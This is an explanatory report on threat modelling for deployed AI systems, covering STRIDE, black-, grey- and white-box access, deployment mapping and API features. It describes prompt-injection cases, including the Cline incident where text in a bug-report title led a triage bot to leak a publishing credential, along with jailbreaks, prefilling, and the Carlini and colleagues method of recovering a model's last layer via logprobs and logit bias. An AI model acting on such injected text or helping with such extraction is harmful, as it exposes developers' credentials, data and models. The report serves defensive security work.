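# Threat modelling for deployed AI systems and the estimation of attackers' access

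## What a threat model of an AI system contains

A threat model is a structured description of what someone could attack or abuse in a system, who might do so, what access they would have and what the consequences would be. Software engineers developed much of the practice in the 1990s to find weaknesses while a product was still easy to change. They now apply it to chatbots, to AI agents (programs in which a model takes actions as well as writing text) and to the large models on which both are built.

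Accounts of threat models differ in wording but agree on most of the parts. An asset is anything worth protecting. An adversary is a person or group that wants to damage the asset or use it for their own ends. Access is what the adversary can reach and do. A route to harm leads from that access to some damage, and a countermeasure blocks the route or makes it harder to follow. For machine-learning systems, *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists assets, adversaries, vulnerabilities, attack vectors and mitigations. Its adversaries include competitors who want to steal a model, criminals who exploit an API (the interface through which other software sends requests to a model) and insiders who corrupt a dataset. The list has no separate entry for access, but a threat model of an AI system should have one, because the same model may be available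 through a chat window, an API and a download link, and an attacker can do far more with the download than with the chat window.

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) gives an example that contains all the parts of a threat model. A company's security team uses an AI assistant that summarises alerts, looks up intelligence on known threats and recommends how seriously to take each incident. The asset is correct triage. The adversary wants the assistant to treat a serious incident as minor. They have no password or access to the company's servers, but they can put text where the assistant will later read it. This is prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in content that a model reads. If the assistant takes the text for an instruction, it downgrades the incident and no human analyst hears of it. A review that looked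 only for break-ins would miss this attack, because the adversary doesn't break into anything. Possible countermeasures include checking what the assistant retrieves, limiting the tools it can use and having a person confirm high-impact decisions.

In its guidance on threat modelling for AI, Microsoft advises teams to identify assets before considering attacks. Its list extends beyond databases and passwords to users' safety, their trust in the system's output, and the integrity of an agent's actions. Microsoft says teams tend to under-protect the more abstract assets, although failures there do the most lasting damage.

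### Four questions

Most engineers organise the work around four questions that Adam Shostack, a security consultant formerly at Microsoft, refined between 2006 and 2014. The first is "What are we working on?", and teams usually answer it with a diagram of how data move through the system. An earlier version, reproduced in Packt's *How To Use This Book*, began "What are you building?" In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) explains that the wording changed because "building" pulls a team into reviewing the whole product, including parts it can no longer easily change. The newer wording suits AI well because a firm that puts a support chatbot on top of another company's model works on the instructions, the data and the tools, but cannot change the model.

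The second question is "What can go wrong?", which is worded plainly enough for an executive and an engineer to answer together. The third is "What are we going to do about it?", and the answer need not be a technical fix. A team can reduce a risk, remove it by dropping a feature, pass it to someone else or accept it. As an example of dropping a feature, Shostack describes a firm that decides not to collect pictures of identity documents at sign-up because it would then have to protect them. AI developers face the same trade-off when they want to know who their users are.

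The last question is whether the team did a good job. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, changes "good" to "good enough". Shostack sees the point of this change for beginners but thinks it draws attention away from long-term results, such as whether later tests and incident reports reveal fewer problems.

In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) followed much the same sequence with a sandboxed chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They mapped the system and identified the emails as the place where untrusted text came in. They then ran fifty attack prompts three times each, and 80% of the attempts succeeded. After they changed how the system handled retrieved text and hardened its standing instructions, the rate fell to 15%, and they recorded the remaining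 risk as medium. Fifty prompts against one small model are weak evidence for the size of that improvement, particularly since a real attacker would adapt to the fix. But they answered the fourth question with a measurement, which many threat models lack.

### STRIDE and the attacks it misses

The question "What can go wrong?" is hard to answer from scratch, so many teams use a checklist. The best known is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. Each letter stands for a type of threat, and Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz give an AI example of each. Their example of spoofing is a website that poses as a free gateway to a famous model and records the private code that visitors paste in. For tampering, someone plants examples in the training data so that the model later misclassifies on cue. Repudiation means that people can deny what they did, as when logging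 is switched off and nobody can trace a harmful output to its cause. For information disclosure, an attacker reconstructs patients' data by repeatedly querying a medical model. For denial of service, an attacker sends inputs that make the model use as much energy and time as possible. For elevation of privilege, a user jailbreaks a chatbot by finding an input that gets it to do what its guardrails should block.

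Kohnfelder and Garg had conventional software in mind, where behaviour follows from code that somebody wrote. Several attacks on machine learning instead exploit what a model has learned. In a perturbation attack, small changes to an input, often invisible to a person, make the model misread it. Other attacks work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or copy a model's abilities by querying it at length. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) added these attacks to Microsoft's standard practice and gave each a parallel in traditional security. Some of these parallels fit better than others. A perturbation that makes the model see something the attacker chose counts as elevation of privilege, while one that only makes the model wrong counts as a temporary denial of service. The technique is nearly the same, and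 an analyst checking one category at a time could easily miss it under either heading.

Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* (2020) found that most machine-learning attacks map easily onto STRIDE, but that perturbation attacks are harder to fit. In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack doubted that a STRIDE analysis would uncover perturbation attacks unless the analysts had special training. He left open whether to fit new attacks into the six STRIDE categories or start a new scheme. Since then, *ASTRIDE* (2025) has added a seventh category for attacks specific to AI agents, while *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* has kept the six and added machine-learning assets to the diagram of a healthcare system. The diagram probably matters more than the categories, because an extra category helps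 analysts who already know what belongs in it, while a diagram that includes the training data shows anyone that somebody supplies that data.

### The model and the system built on it

An AI model is a set of weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and the code to run them. The system is the model plus its standing instructions, the documents it can search, the tools and accounts it can use, the filters around it and the staff who act on its output. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), points out that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, host it and build the application. A weakness in one widely used model can therefore reach many products, and each product adds its own weaknesses, such as access to private data that the model alone never had.

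The distinction also determines what counts as a successful attack. A model error may be harmless in one product and critical in another, so Allahbakhsh and colleagues count a bad output as a penetration of the system only if an adversary had a feasible path, the adversary induced the behaviour, and the system failed at something it exists to do. By this standard, a screenshot of a chatbot producing something offensive is evidence about the model, but it is weak evidence about the system until someone explains who would want the output and what they could do with it.

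Guardrails, which many sources call "safeguards", are measures that make misuse harder. They too can be part of the model or of the system around it. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and the effects of that training are stored in the weights and copied with them. Identity checks, account monitoring and classifiers that screen requests belong to the surrounding system, so they constrain only people who use the model through that system.

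### Threats to the system and threats through it

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal. Three of the four goals come from ordinary computer security: stopping others from using the system, making it produce wrong or hostile results, and extracting private information, including details of the model itself. The fourth, "misuse enablement", is specific to generative AI and means getting around restrictions that the owner has placed on the system's use. In this case the system may still work well for the attacker, and the harm falls on someone who has never used it.

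The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a chapter on misuse of this sort, covering criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the report's definition of misuse as someone intentionally using an AI system to cause harm or for criminal purposes. A separate chapter covers malfunctions, including loss of control over AI. These need a different analysis because they involve no outside adversary whose access one could estimate.

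Theft and misuse both have such an adversary, but the estimates of access differ. A thief who wants a company's weights normally starts outside the company and has to get in, so the estimate depends on how well the company guards its servers, how many employees hold the right credentials and who has the resources to defeat those protections. A misuser may just open an account, so the estimate depends on how many people can sign up, what an account lets them do and how long it takes them to get past the guardrails. Marshall and colleagues observed in 2019 that many attacks on machine learning begin with legitimate access to an API. Some thefts do too, since a model can be copied through its API by someone with an ordinary login. A successful theft of weights also changes the misuse estimate, because the thief and anyone the thief gives the model to can run it without the developer's classifiers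 or account checks.

Jailbreaks belong with misuse. Security researchers call a jailbreak universal if it works across a class of requests, so the attacker does not need a new one for each request. Vassilev and colleagues note that the same techniques often work on different models and for different kinds of misuse, so they can classify jailbreaks without specifying the attacker's purpose. A threat model must also consider how much a jailbreak matters, which depends on what the model can do once it complies and on its uplift, roughly how much better the attacker fares than they would without the AI system.

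### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

The terms white-box, grey-box and black-box describe how deep someone's access goes, but authors use them inconsistently. Vassilev and colleagues define them by what an attacker knows. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) is about outside experts who test models before release, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) is about investigators who arrive after an incident.

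| Work | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Little or no knowledge of the system; perhaps the ability to query it | Partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the weights | Full knowledge, including training data and architecture |
| Charnock and colleagues | Queries and outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Some internals, such as the probabilities behind each output | Everything, including the ability to fine-tune |
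| *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* | Inputs, outputs and visible behaviour | Logs, instructions and records of tool use, without the weights | Weights, training data and the process that produced them |

The most practical way to classify attackers when estimating what they can do is by their access to the model. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, or the ability to fine-tune it by training it further on the attacker's own examples. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and can compute anything from them. Each level includes the ones before it, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also treats them this way.

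Fine-tuning is the type of access that sources classify least consistently. Charnock and colleagues put it under white-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* puts custom fine-tuning in an "outside-the-box" category with source code and internal documents. For attackers, it fits best between black-box and white-box access, because some developers offer fine-tuning through a public API, which lets a customer alter a model's behaviour, and possibly its refusals, without seeing the weights.

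### Why access comes first

Shostack's 2020 post examines an attack, described by Microsoft, in which noise added to an X-ray image makes a model report a healthy scan as abnormal. Microsoft had stated that the attacker needs no special privileges. Shostack sketched the hospital's system and noticed that the attacker would have to put the altered image back into the store of clinical images, which does require special privileges. The attack on the model was real, but far fewer people could carry it out than Microsoft's description implied.

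Allahbakhsh and colleagues treat a claim of penetration as weak if it assumes access that the attacker would not have. For example, a test can reasonably assume that an attacker could change a model's weights if the attacker has broken into the place where the company stores them, but not if the attacker is an ordinary user. Vassilev and colleagues nonetheless defend white-box testing, which gives the attacker nearly full access, as a way to see how a system performs in the worst case. The two positions are compatible as long as the worst case isn't treated as a prediction. A white-box result shows what could happen if an attacker knew everything about the system, but someone still has to estimate how likely that is.

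Access is also the part of a threat model that developers control most. They decide whether to publish the weights, sell access through an API or admit only customers they have checked, but they cannot choose who wants to do harm or how skilled those people are. Vassilev and colleagues note that these release decisions affect which attacks are possible.

The work therefore follows a fixed order. The analyst first identifies every channel through which people or data reach the deployed model, then works out what access each channel gives and which actors could get it, from amateurs to state intelligence services. The analyst needs those answers to estimate expected harm, which also depends on what the actors want and how much the model would help them. The estimate guides the choice of guardrails, and legislators and developers can use it to set rules on who may have the model and on what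 terms. Errors in the early steps carry through to the later ones. If a company believes that its model is accessible only through a login, but an old API still accepts requests from anyone, it will consider the wrong set of attackers, and its estimate of harm will be wrong however carefully it does the rest.

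## Mapping where a system runs and who can reach it

The map of a deployment shows every place where an AI system runs and everyone who can put something into it or get something out. A team draws the map in six steps. The team first lists the deployment surfaces, the channels through which people or data reach the model. Next it traces how data move between these surfaces, and then it marks the trust boundaries, where data or commands from someone outside the team's control enter a part of the system that the team relies on. Finally, the team notes who controls each input, records what the system can read and do, and works out which positions an attacker could occupy.

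The example here is an invented company that has trained a model to write and explain code, and sells it in three products: a chat app, an API and an agent. Subscribers to the chat app type questions and read the answers. Firms that pay for the API build the model into their own software and can fine-tune it on their own examples. The agent works inside a customer's code repository, the shared store of a project's files and their history, where it reads code, runs tests and proposes changes.

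### Listing the surfaces

The three products are easy to list, but the company may also have a forgotten old API, a feedback form whose contents are used in later training, and a dashboard where support staff can read conversations. It may also run its own agent on its own code. Microsoft advises teams to map the system as it actually operates, because design documents often show a simplified version. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary set of thirteen principles, calls for an inventory of assets and the connections between them.

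Unused functions belong on the list too. Suppose the coding model can read images, although the chat app accepts only text. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* advises teams to consider what an attacker could do by giving such a model images anyway. The government commissioned the guide to show organisations how to follow the code.

The map needs a separate entry for each surface, even when several share a model, because their users and guardrails can differ. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) describes two releases of the same weights. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to general users and has guardrails that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those guardrails for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities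 and is available to every enterprise customer. Most of those customers have no direct access to Mythos 5.1, but they receive the results of its work on their code.

### Following the data

In the chat app, a subscriber's message goes to the company's server, which adds the standing instructions and the earlier conversation and passes the whole text to the model. The answer goes back to the subscriber, and a copy goes into the logs. The most obvious trust boundary is where the message arrives at the server, because the company can't control what a subscriber types.

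Language models need another boundary inside the prompt. An ordinary program keeps commands apart from data, but a language model receives both in a single stream, as Microsoft points out, and may act on any part of it. Microsoft therefore treats prompt assembly as a security boundary. The coding agent's prompt, for example, can contain the company's instructions, a developer's request, a source file, a stranger's bug report and the output of a test. At least four different people or organisations wrote that text, and the diagram should show each of them.

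Data also cross a boundary on the way out, when the system acts on what the model has written. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, a post from the security firm NCC Group, nccdavid (2024) proposed treating language models as possible attackers, especially when they handle untrusted data. The post describes a model that compares financial records and can read several users' data at once, although the ordinary interface shows each user much less. Anyone who can steer that model can get around the interface's limits. nccdavid concludes that a system should deny the model whatever it would deny an attacker.

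Taken strictly, that rule would forbid the coding agent, because the agent has to read private code to fix it. The UK code, published a year later, is more permissive and allows an AI system the permissions its function requires, provided that someone has assessed the risk. Sotiropoulos suggests an exercise in the spirit of the stricter rule. The team lists every integration and its permissions, gives the list to a security specialist and asks what harm the specialist could do to the organisation with those permissions.

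### Four positions for an attacker

Once the inputs and permissions are on the diagram, the team can ask which positions an attacker might occupy. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) sorts attackers by their position in the system rather than by identity. It uses three classes: a supply-chain adversary, who can influence components before they reach the system; an API-level attacker, who can only send requests and see the results; and an insider with authorised access to data. A map of a language model should also include anyone who writes content that the model reads, because that person may have no login, supply no component and work for none of the organisations involved.

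| Position | Chat app | API with fine-tuning | Agent in a repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside user | Any subscriber | Customers, the users of customers' products, anyone with a leaked key | Developers at the customer's firm, anyone who takes over their accounts |
| Author of content | Someone whose text a subscriber pastes in | Authors of any document that a customer's product passes to the model | Anyone who can file a bug report, propose a change or write a page the agent reads |
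| Supplier | Providers of training data, software libraries and hosting | The same, plus whoever prepared a customer's fine-tuning examples | The same as for the chat app, plus makers of plugins and of packages in the customer's code |
| Insider | The company's staff | The same, plus customers' staff who hold keys or fine-tuning data | The company's staff, plus everyone who can write to the customer's repository |

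With the API, the company no longer knows who many of its model's users are. A customer's users never sign up with the company, and a stranger with a leaked key can send requests in the customer's name. The agent mainly increases the number of people who can write text that the model reads. If the repository is public, almost anyone can file a bug report, and the agent may read it within minutes.

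What an attacker gains from a position also depends on the deployment. The chat app only produces text, and a person has to decide whether to use that text. What a product built on the API can do depends on what the customer has connected to it, which the company may not know. The agent can read private code, including any passwords left in it, and can run commands and change files.

Suppliers are easy to overlook because they never touch the finished product. In September 2026, researchers at AIR Security disclosed a flaw in how four coding agents install plugins. Switching from one of these agents to another would not have protected a customer. The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* presents the flaw as an immediate risk to businesses. Trent (2026) reports in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that it let unreviewed code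 run on a developer's machine without the developer clicking anything. Trent adds that coding agents inherit the developer's privileges, so a plugin's supplier could gain them too.

### Prompt injection as access without an account

Logins and identity checks do not stop a prompt injection, because the attacker only has to write something that the agent will read, which may take just a few minutes. The agent's permissions then limit the damage. An attacker might obtain the contents of a folder that the agent can read, or publish software if the agent is able to.

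An AI agent often acts with somebody else's permissions. In July, Underhill (2026) reported in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that hidden text in Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service for managing software projects, could lead coding agents to use a developer's permissions to reach sensitive data. An attacker with no right to see the data could therefore reach it through an agent working for a developer who had that right.

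In February 2026 an attack of this kind hit Cline, which makes a coding agent. Cline used an AI bot to sort bug reports on its public repository, and the attacker needed only the ability to file a report. According to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), relaying a blog post from grith.ai, the attacker used text in a report's title to obtain the credential for publishing Cline's command-line program. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) dates the unauthorised release to 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February and the corrected one to 11:23 a.m. In those eight hours the unauthorised version had about 4,000 downloads. It installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's machine without consent.

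Accounts differ on how serious this was. Cline stresses that OpenClaw is a legitimate project, that the package delivered no malicious code and that Cline's extensions for code editors were unaffected. The grith.ai post emphasises that OpenClaw has full access to the machine it runs on. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second matters more for a threat model, because the attacker could have added a harmful program instead, and their choice not to limited the damage more than any control did.

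Cline's bot for sorting bug reports was an internal tool, so a list of surfaces limited to products would have left it out. Its permissions were also a problem, because sorting bug reports requires no route to the credential that publishes releases. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the attack to a combination of well-understood weaknesses, including one in how the project handled credentials. The security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed the problem on 9 February, eight days before an unknown actor exploited it.

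### How often injections succeed

Success rates for injection attacks depend heavily on the surface. In February 2026, the news site VentureBeat reported results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document in which the developer publishes the model's test results. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

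If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The measured rate after 200 attempts is well below that, which suggests that attacks almost always failed in some test scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. The map should therefore record how many attempts each position allows. A stranger can file bug reports repeatedly, but someone who has to get text into a document that the agent reads once has a single chance.

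Anthropic's later models did better. The AI news site The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. For coding, the agency Digital Applied (2026) quotes a success rate of 0.41% for attacks that adapt to the defence in its analysis of the card for Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark for indirect injections.

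These rates come from the developer's own cards, and figures from different cards are hard to compare. Opus 4.6's rate in coding was 0% and the later Opus 4.8's was 2.09%, which could mean a weaker model or a harder test. A good headline result can also obscure weaker ones. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark but scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that Anthropic had disclosed this quietly beneath a reassuring summary. It also reported comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

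TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, the model had low failure rates against attacks typed straight into the chat and higher ones against attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. In those tests, an attacker without an account, who has to rely on the second route, was therefore more likely to succeed than one typing into the chat. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Even a 2% rate is high for a widely used agent. If that benchmark figure carried over to real use, an attacker with 15 tries at each of 10,000 repositories would succeed in about 200 of them.

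Much more research covers how hostile text reaches an agent than what the agent can do afterwards. In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) screened 743 records and kept 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt with the input side, including injections and jailbreaks, and only 4.7% with the action side, such as tool misuse or sandbox escape. A team can fill part of this gap itself by looking up its agent's permissions.

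### What MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists add

Once the team knows which positions an attacker could occupy, it can use public catalogues, as well as STRIDE, to find threats to look for from each one. ATLAS, published by the American non-profit MITRE, lists the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against AI systems, with mitigations for each. It is a companion to MITRE's ATT&CK, which covers conventional computer systems. OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a short list of risks for products that use large language models. Its AI Exchange is a longer catalogue of threats and controls that also covers other kinds of machine learning.

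For the coding agent, the team would use the Top 10's entry on "excessive agency" to ask whether the agent needs the power to publish anything, and the entry on supply chains to examine the plugins. ATLAS is more useful to the part of the company that trains the model, where an attacker might corrupt data long before customers see the product.

Huang and colleagues point out that ATLAS provides a vocabulary but no procedure for assessing a particular system, so they built one. An assessor inspects configuration files, logs and scan reports and scores each security control from 0 to 3. Fixed rules then turn the scores into a feasibility level for each ATLAS technique. They tried the procedure on five open-source projects, then recalculated the results as if the developers had raised a chosen set of controls to 3. In vLLM, a program for running language models, the number of techniques in the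 lowest feasibility band rose from zero to nine. The worst-case risk did not change, because some techniques depended on controls outside the chosen set.

Their method assumes that the attacker already holds the relevant position and can try repeatedly, and they warn against treating feasibility as probability. A catalogue is limited in the same way. It can describe what a malicious plugin supplier might do, but the company has to find out for itself how many people could become one.

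### What the UK guide asks of different deployments

Sotiropoulos works through four kinds of deployment and sets each a different task.

| Deployment | What the team should model | Suggested catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot built on another firm's model | Data flows through the app, threats specific to language models, and functions of the model that the app does not use | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications |
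| Fraud detection with an adapted open model | The development environment as well as the running system, including corrupted training data and attempts to evade detection | OWASP AI Exchange |
| Large model sold through an API | Development and operation, jailbreaks, data extraction, and scenarios for how customers use the API | MITRE ATT&CK and ATLAS |
| Language model released openly | Training, how others might use the model, and the safeguards that would protect them | MITRE ATLAS or OWASP AI Exchange |

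The coding company falls into the third row. A shop that builds a customer-service bot on the company's API falls into the first, and the two maps should meet at the API. The same threat can have a different priority in different deployments. Sotiropoulos rates indirect prompt injection as a high risk for a recruitment chatbot and a low risk for one that summarises internal documents. These ratings make sense given who controls the input. Job applicants write their own CVs and have a motive to influence the result, while a firm's own staff write most of its internal documents.

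Sotiropoulos's guide places misuse outside its scope, although he expects measures such as threat modelling and rate limits to reduce it. A company that followed only the guide would map thieves and injection attackers carefully but could overlook a paying subscriber who wants help with malware. The guide also adjusts the effort to the size of the organisation. In the open-release example, a small team gets a lightweight process with free templates and no formal review. That suits the team's resources, but a small team's model can spread as widely as a large firm's, and the team cannot recall it.

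### Where mapping breaks down

The procedure works best when one organisation can see the whole system. This was already becoming uncommon in 2023, according to *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, from the British and American cyber security agencies (NCSC and CISA). Suppose that one of the coding company's API customers makes a programming tutor for adults, and another firm puts the tutor into an app for schools. The coding company's map shows nothing beyond the first customer's API key, and nobody at the company has considered that children might be using its system.

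More diligence would only partly help, because a team can list every surface it operates but not every product that strangers will build on them. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, acknowledges that general-purpose systems have so many applications that it is difficult to anticipate all the risks.

The guidelines address this by making providers of AI components responsible for the security of users further down the supply chain. Providers should make the safest settings the default and, where they cannot remove a risk, explain it and advise on how to use the component securely. The UK code has since set out in more detail who should warn whom. Developers tell the organisations that deploy the system about threats they could not resolve, so that those organisations can do their own threat modelling, and the organisations tell end users.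 These warnings help customers improve their maps but do little for the company's own, because they go from the company to its customers. The company still has to ask customers what they have built or infer it from their traffic.

Maps also go out of date as systems change. The AI Security Institute suggested retesting a system after significant changes, such as a connection to web search, a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or a new API for fine-tuning. Under the UK code, teams must also repeat threat modelling whenever they introduce or update a setting. If the coding company gives its agent web search, anyone who writes a web page the agent might open becomes a possible attacker, even though the company's customers are the same as before.

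Other people can also change the map. A customer may let the agent merge its own changes without review, which raises the maximum possible damage even though the company's product stays the same. An outside developer may release software that turns a plain text API into an agent, or a researcher may publish a new way around the safeguards. The institute lists such external developments as reasons to test again. The code's rule on settings does not cover them, so they come under its general requirement for regular reviews. Sotiropoulos allows "regularly" to mean anything from continuously to once a year, but Cline had eight days between the disclosure and the attack.

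## What each interface gives an attacker

After mapping its surfaces, a team has to write down what a person at each one can learn about the model and make it do. Providers of hosted models, which run on the provider's own computers, offer different levels of access. At the most basic level, a user types text and reads text. With more access, a customer can write the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), adjust how the model picks its words, see the probabilities behind them, read some of its reasoning, connect it to tools and train it further. Someone who has downloaded or stolen the weights doesn't need a provider to grant any of this access.

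Since 2024, the large providers have removed or narrowed most of the intermediate levels of access to their newest models, while the tools those models can use have become much more powerful. A threat model based on an older paper's list of attacker powers will probably overestimate what an outsider can learn about the AI model and underestimate what they can get it to do.

### Text in and text out

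A subscriber to a chat app has the least access, but can still attempt a jailbreak or make a rough copy of the model by training another model on its answers to many questions. With an API, an attacker can also use a script to send thousands of requests in the time it takes a person to type one.

Providers can't remove this level of access without closing the product, so they limit the number of requests and screen what passes through. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes classifiers that can decline a request to one of its recent models. They cover cyber harm, biological harm, attempts to extract the model's reasoning and a general category for other harms. They also cover help with building competing AI models, so Anthropic screens for some commercial threats as well as dangerous misuse.

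### The system prompt and the conversation so far

In a chat app the provider writes the system prompt, but an API customer writes their own and can falsely tell the model that it is working for a hospital or a security firm. The customer's software usually sends the earlier conversation with each request, so an attacker can alter it or invent turns. Some APIs also allowed "prefilling", in which the customer writes the opening of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Honest developers used this to get a fixed format, but an attacker could use it to give the answer an opening that the model would not have written itself.

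Providers are dropping support for prefilling. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists it among the requests that return an error, and Google tells developers to remove prefilled turns from requests to its newer Flash models. With Fable 5.2, the API also rejects a request by default if the customer has changed the system prompt, the tools or earlier messages partway through a conversation and sends back reasoning that the model produced before the change.

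These checks protect the continuity of a conversation, but they do not verify the customer's claims. A customer can still start a new conversation with any system prompt.

### Sampling settings

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and picks from the likely candidates. The temperature setting makes the choice more or less random, and the top-p and top-k settings exclude unlikely tokens. An attacker who controls these settings can get unusual answers from a model more quickly, or make its behaviour more repeatable while testing variations of a request.

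Anthropic restricted the sampling settings in stages. In August 2025, its *Release Notes* told developers to specify temperature or top-p but not both. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 ignored all three settings. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* states that Gemini 3.6 Flash also ignores custom values.

Limits on temperature settings may have been introduced for reasons other than security. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommends the default temperature because the model reasons best at that setting and may otherwise get stuck in loops. Such limits take some control away from attackers, who can still resend the same request and hope for a different answer.

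### Token probabilities and the 2024 extraction study

Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text, usually as logarithms called "logprobs". Developers use them to judge how confident a model is. A related setting, logit bias, lets customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used these two seemingly harmless features to recover part of several commercial models through their APIs.

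The attack needed an ordinary API account, the log-probabilities of the top five tokens and the logit-bias setting. It recovered the model's last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. The scores are *W·g*, where *g* is a list of *h* internal values and *W* is a table with one row per token and *h* columns. A vocabulary can contain 100,000 tokens, while *h* is typically a few thousand. The scores are therefore highly redundant, and this redundancy reveals *h* and, up to an unknown linear transformation, *W*.

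The price was low. For OpenAI's small ada model, finding *h* (1,024) cost $1 and recovering the layer cost $4. For babbage, the figures were $2 and $12. Finding *h* for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that recovering the full layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. They did not recover it, and at OpenAI's request they did not publish *h* for those models. OpenAI had permitted the tests and confirmed that the sizes were right.

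The study showed that a stranger could obtain exact parameters of a deployed model, without showing that they could obtain a working copy. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it. But a second research group independently found the same weakness at about the same time, so others could presumably have found it too.

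OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. The study recommended several defences, including a ban on using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request, since the attack was ten times cheaper with both. Later models have tighter restrictions. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, lists both features as unsupported on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In the Google forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer, J_Kvt, asked whether the missing probabilities were a bug. The reply was that Google had intentionally stopped returning them for the 3.x models.

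This level of access has not disappeared entirely. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature, top-p and log-probability settings whenever the model reasons. GPT-6 Astra always reasons, but customers can switch reasoning off on the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, which implies that some of these settings still work on those models. The team should therefore check every model it offers, including the old and cheap ones.

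### Extraction and inversion as a question of budget

Carlini and colleagues' attack is a form of model extraction, which means using queries to copy a model or part of it. They distinguish between attackers who want fidelity, who try to reproduce the original's behaviour on every input, and those who want accuracy, who need only a model that does equally well on some kind of task. *Model inversion* uses queries to reconstruct training data, such as the patients' data in the STRIDE example, while membership inference only establishes whether a particular record was in that data.

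All of these attacks depend on how many queries the attacker can send and how much each answer reveals. Carlini and colleagues measured this for the scores their attack needed. With five log-probabilities per answer, they recovered each score to about 23 bits of precision, using a quarter of a query per score. With logit bias but no log-probabilities, their best method reached 18 bits of precision and needed 3.7 queries per score. Hiding the log-probabilities therefore made the attack much slower but still possible, reducing what it recovered from about 92 useful bits per query to about 5.

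By the same arithmetic, nobody is likely to extract a large model exactly. A model with 100 billion weights stored at 4 bits each contains 400 billion bits. Even at 92 bits per query, which no published attack achieves beyond the last layer, an exact copy would take more than four billion queries. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) listed the isolated parts that researchers had extracted from language models by then: decoding algorithms, prompts and the last layer.

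An approximate copy of a model takes far fewer resources to make than an exact one, because the copier can start with a model that already writes well and train it using only the original's answers. Removing log-probabilities does little to prevent this. Some companies have accused others of using many accounts to copy their models this way on a large scale.

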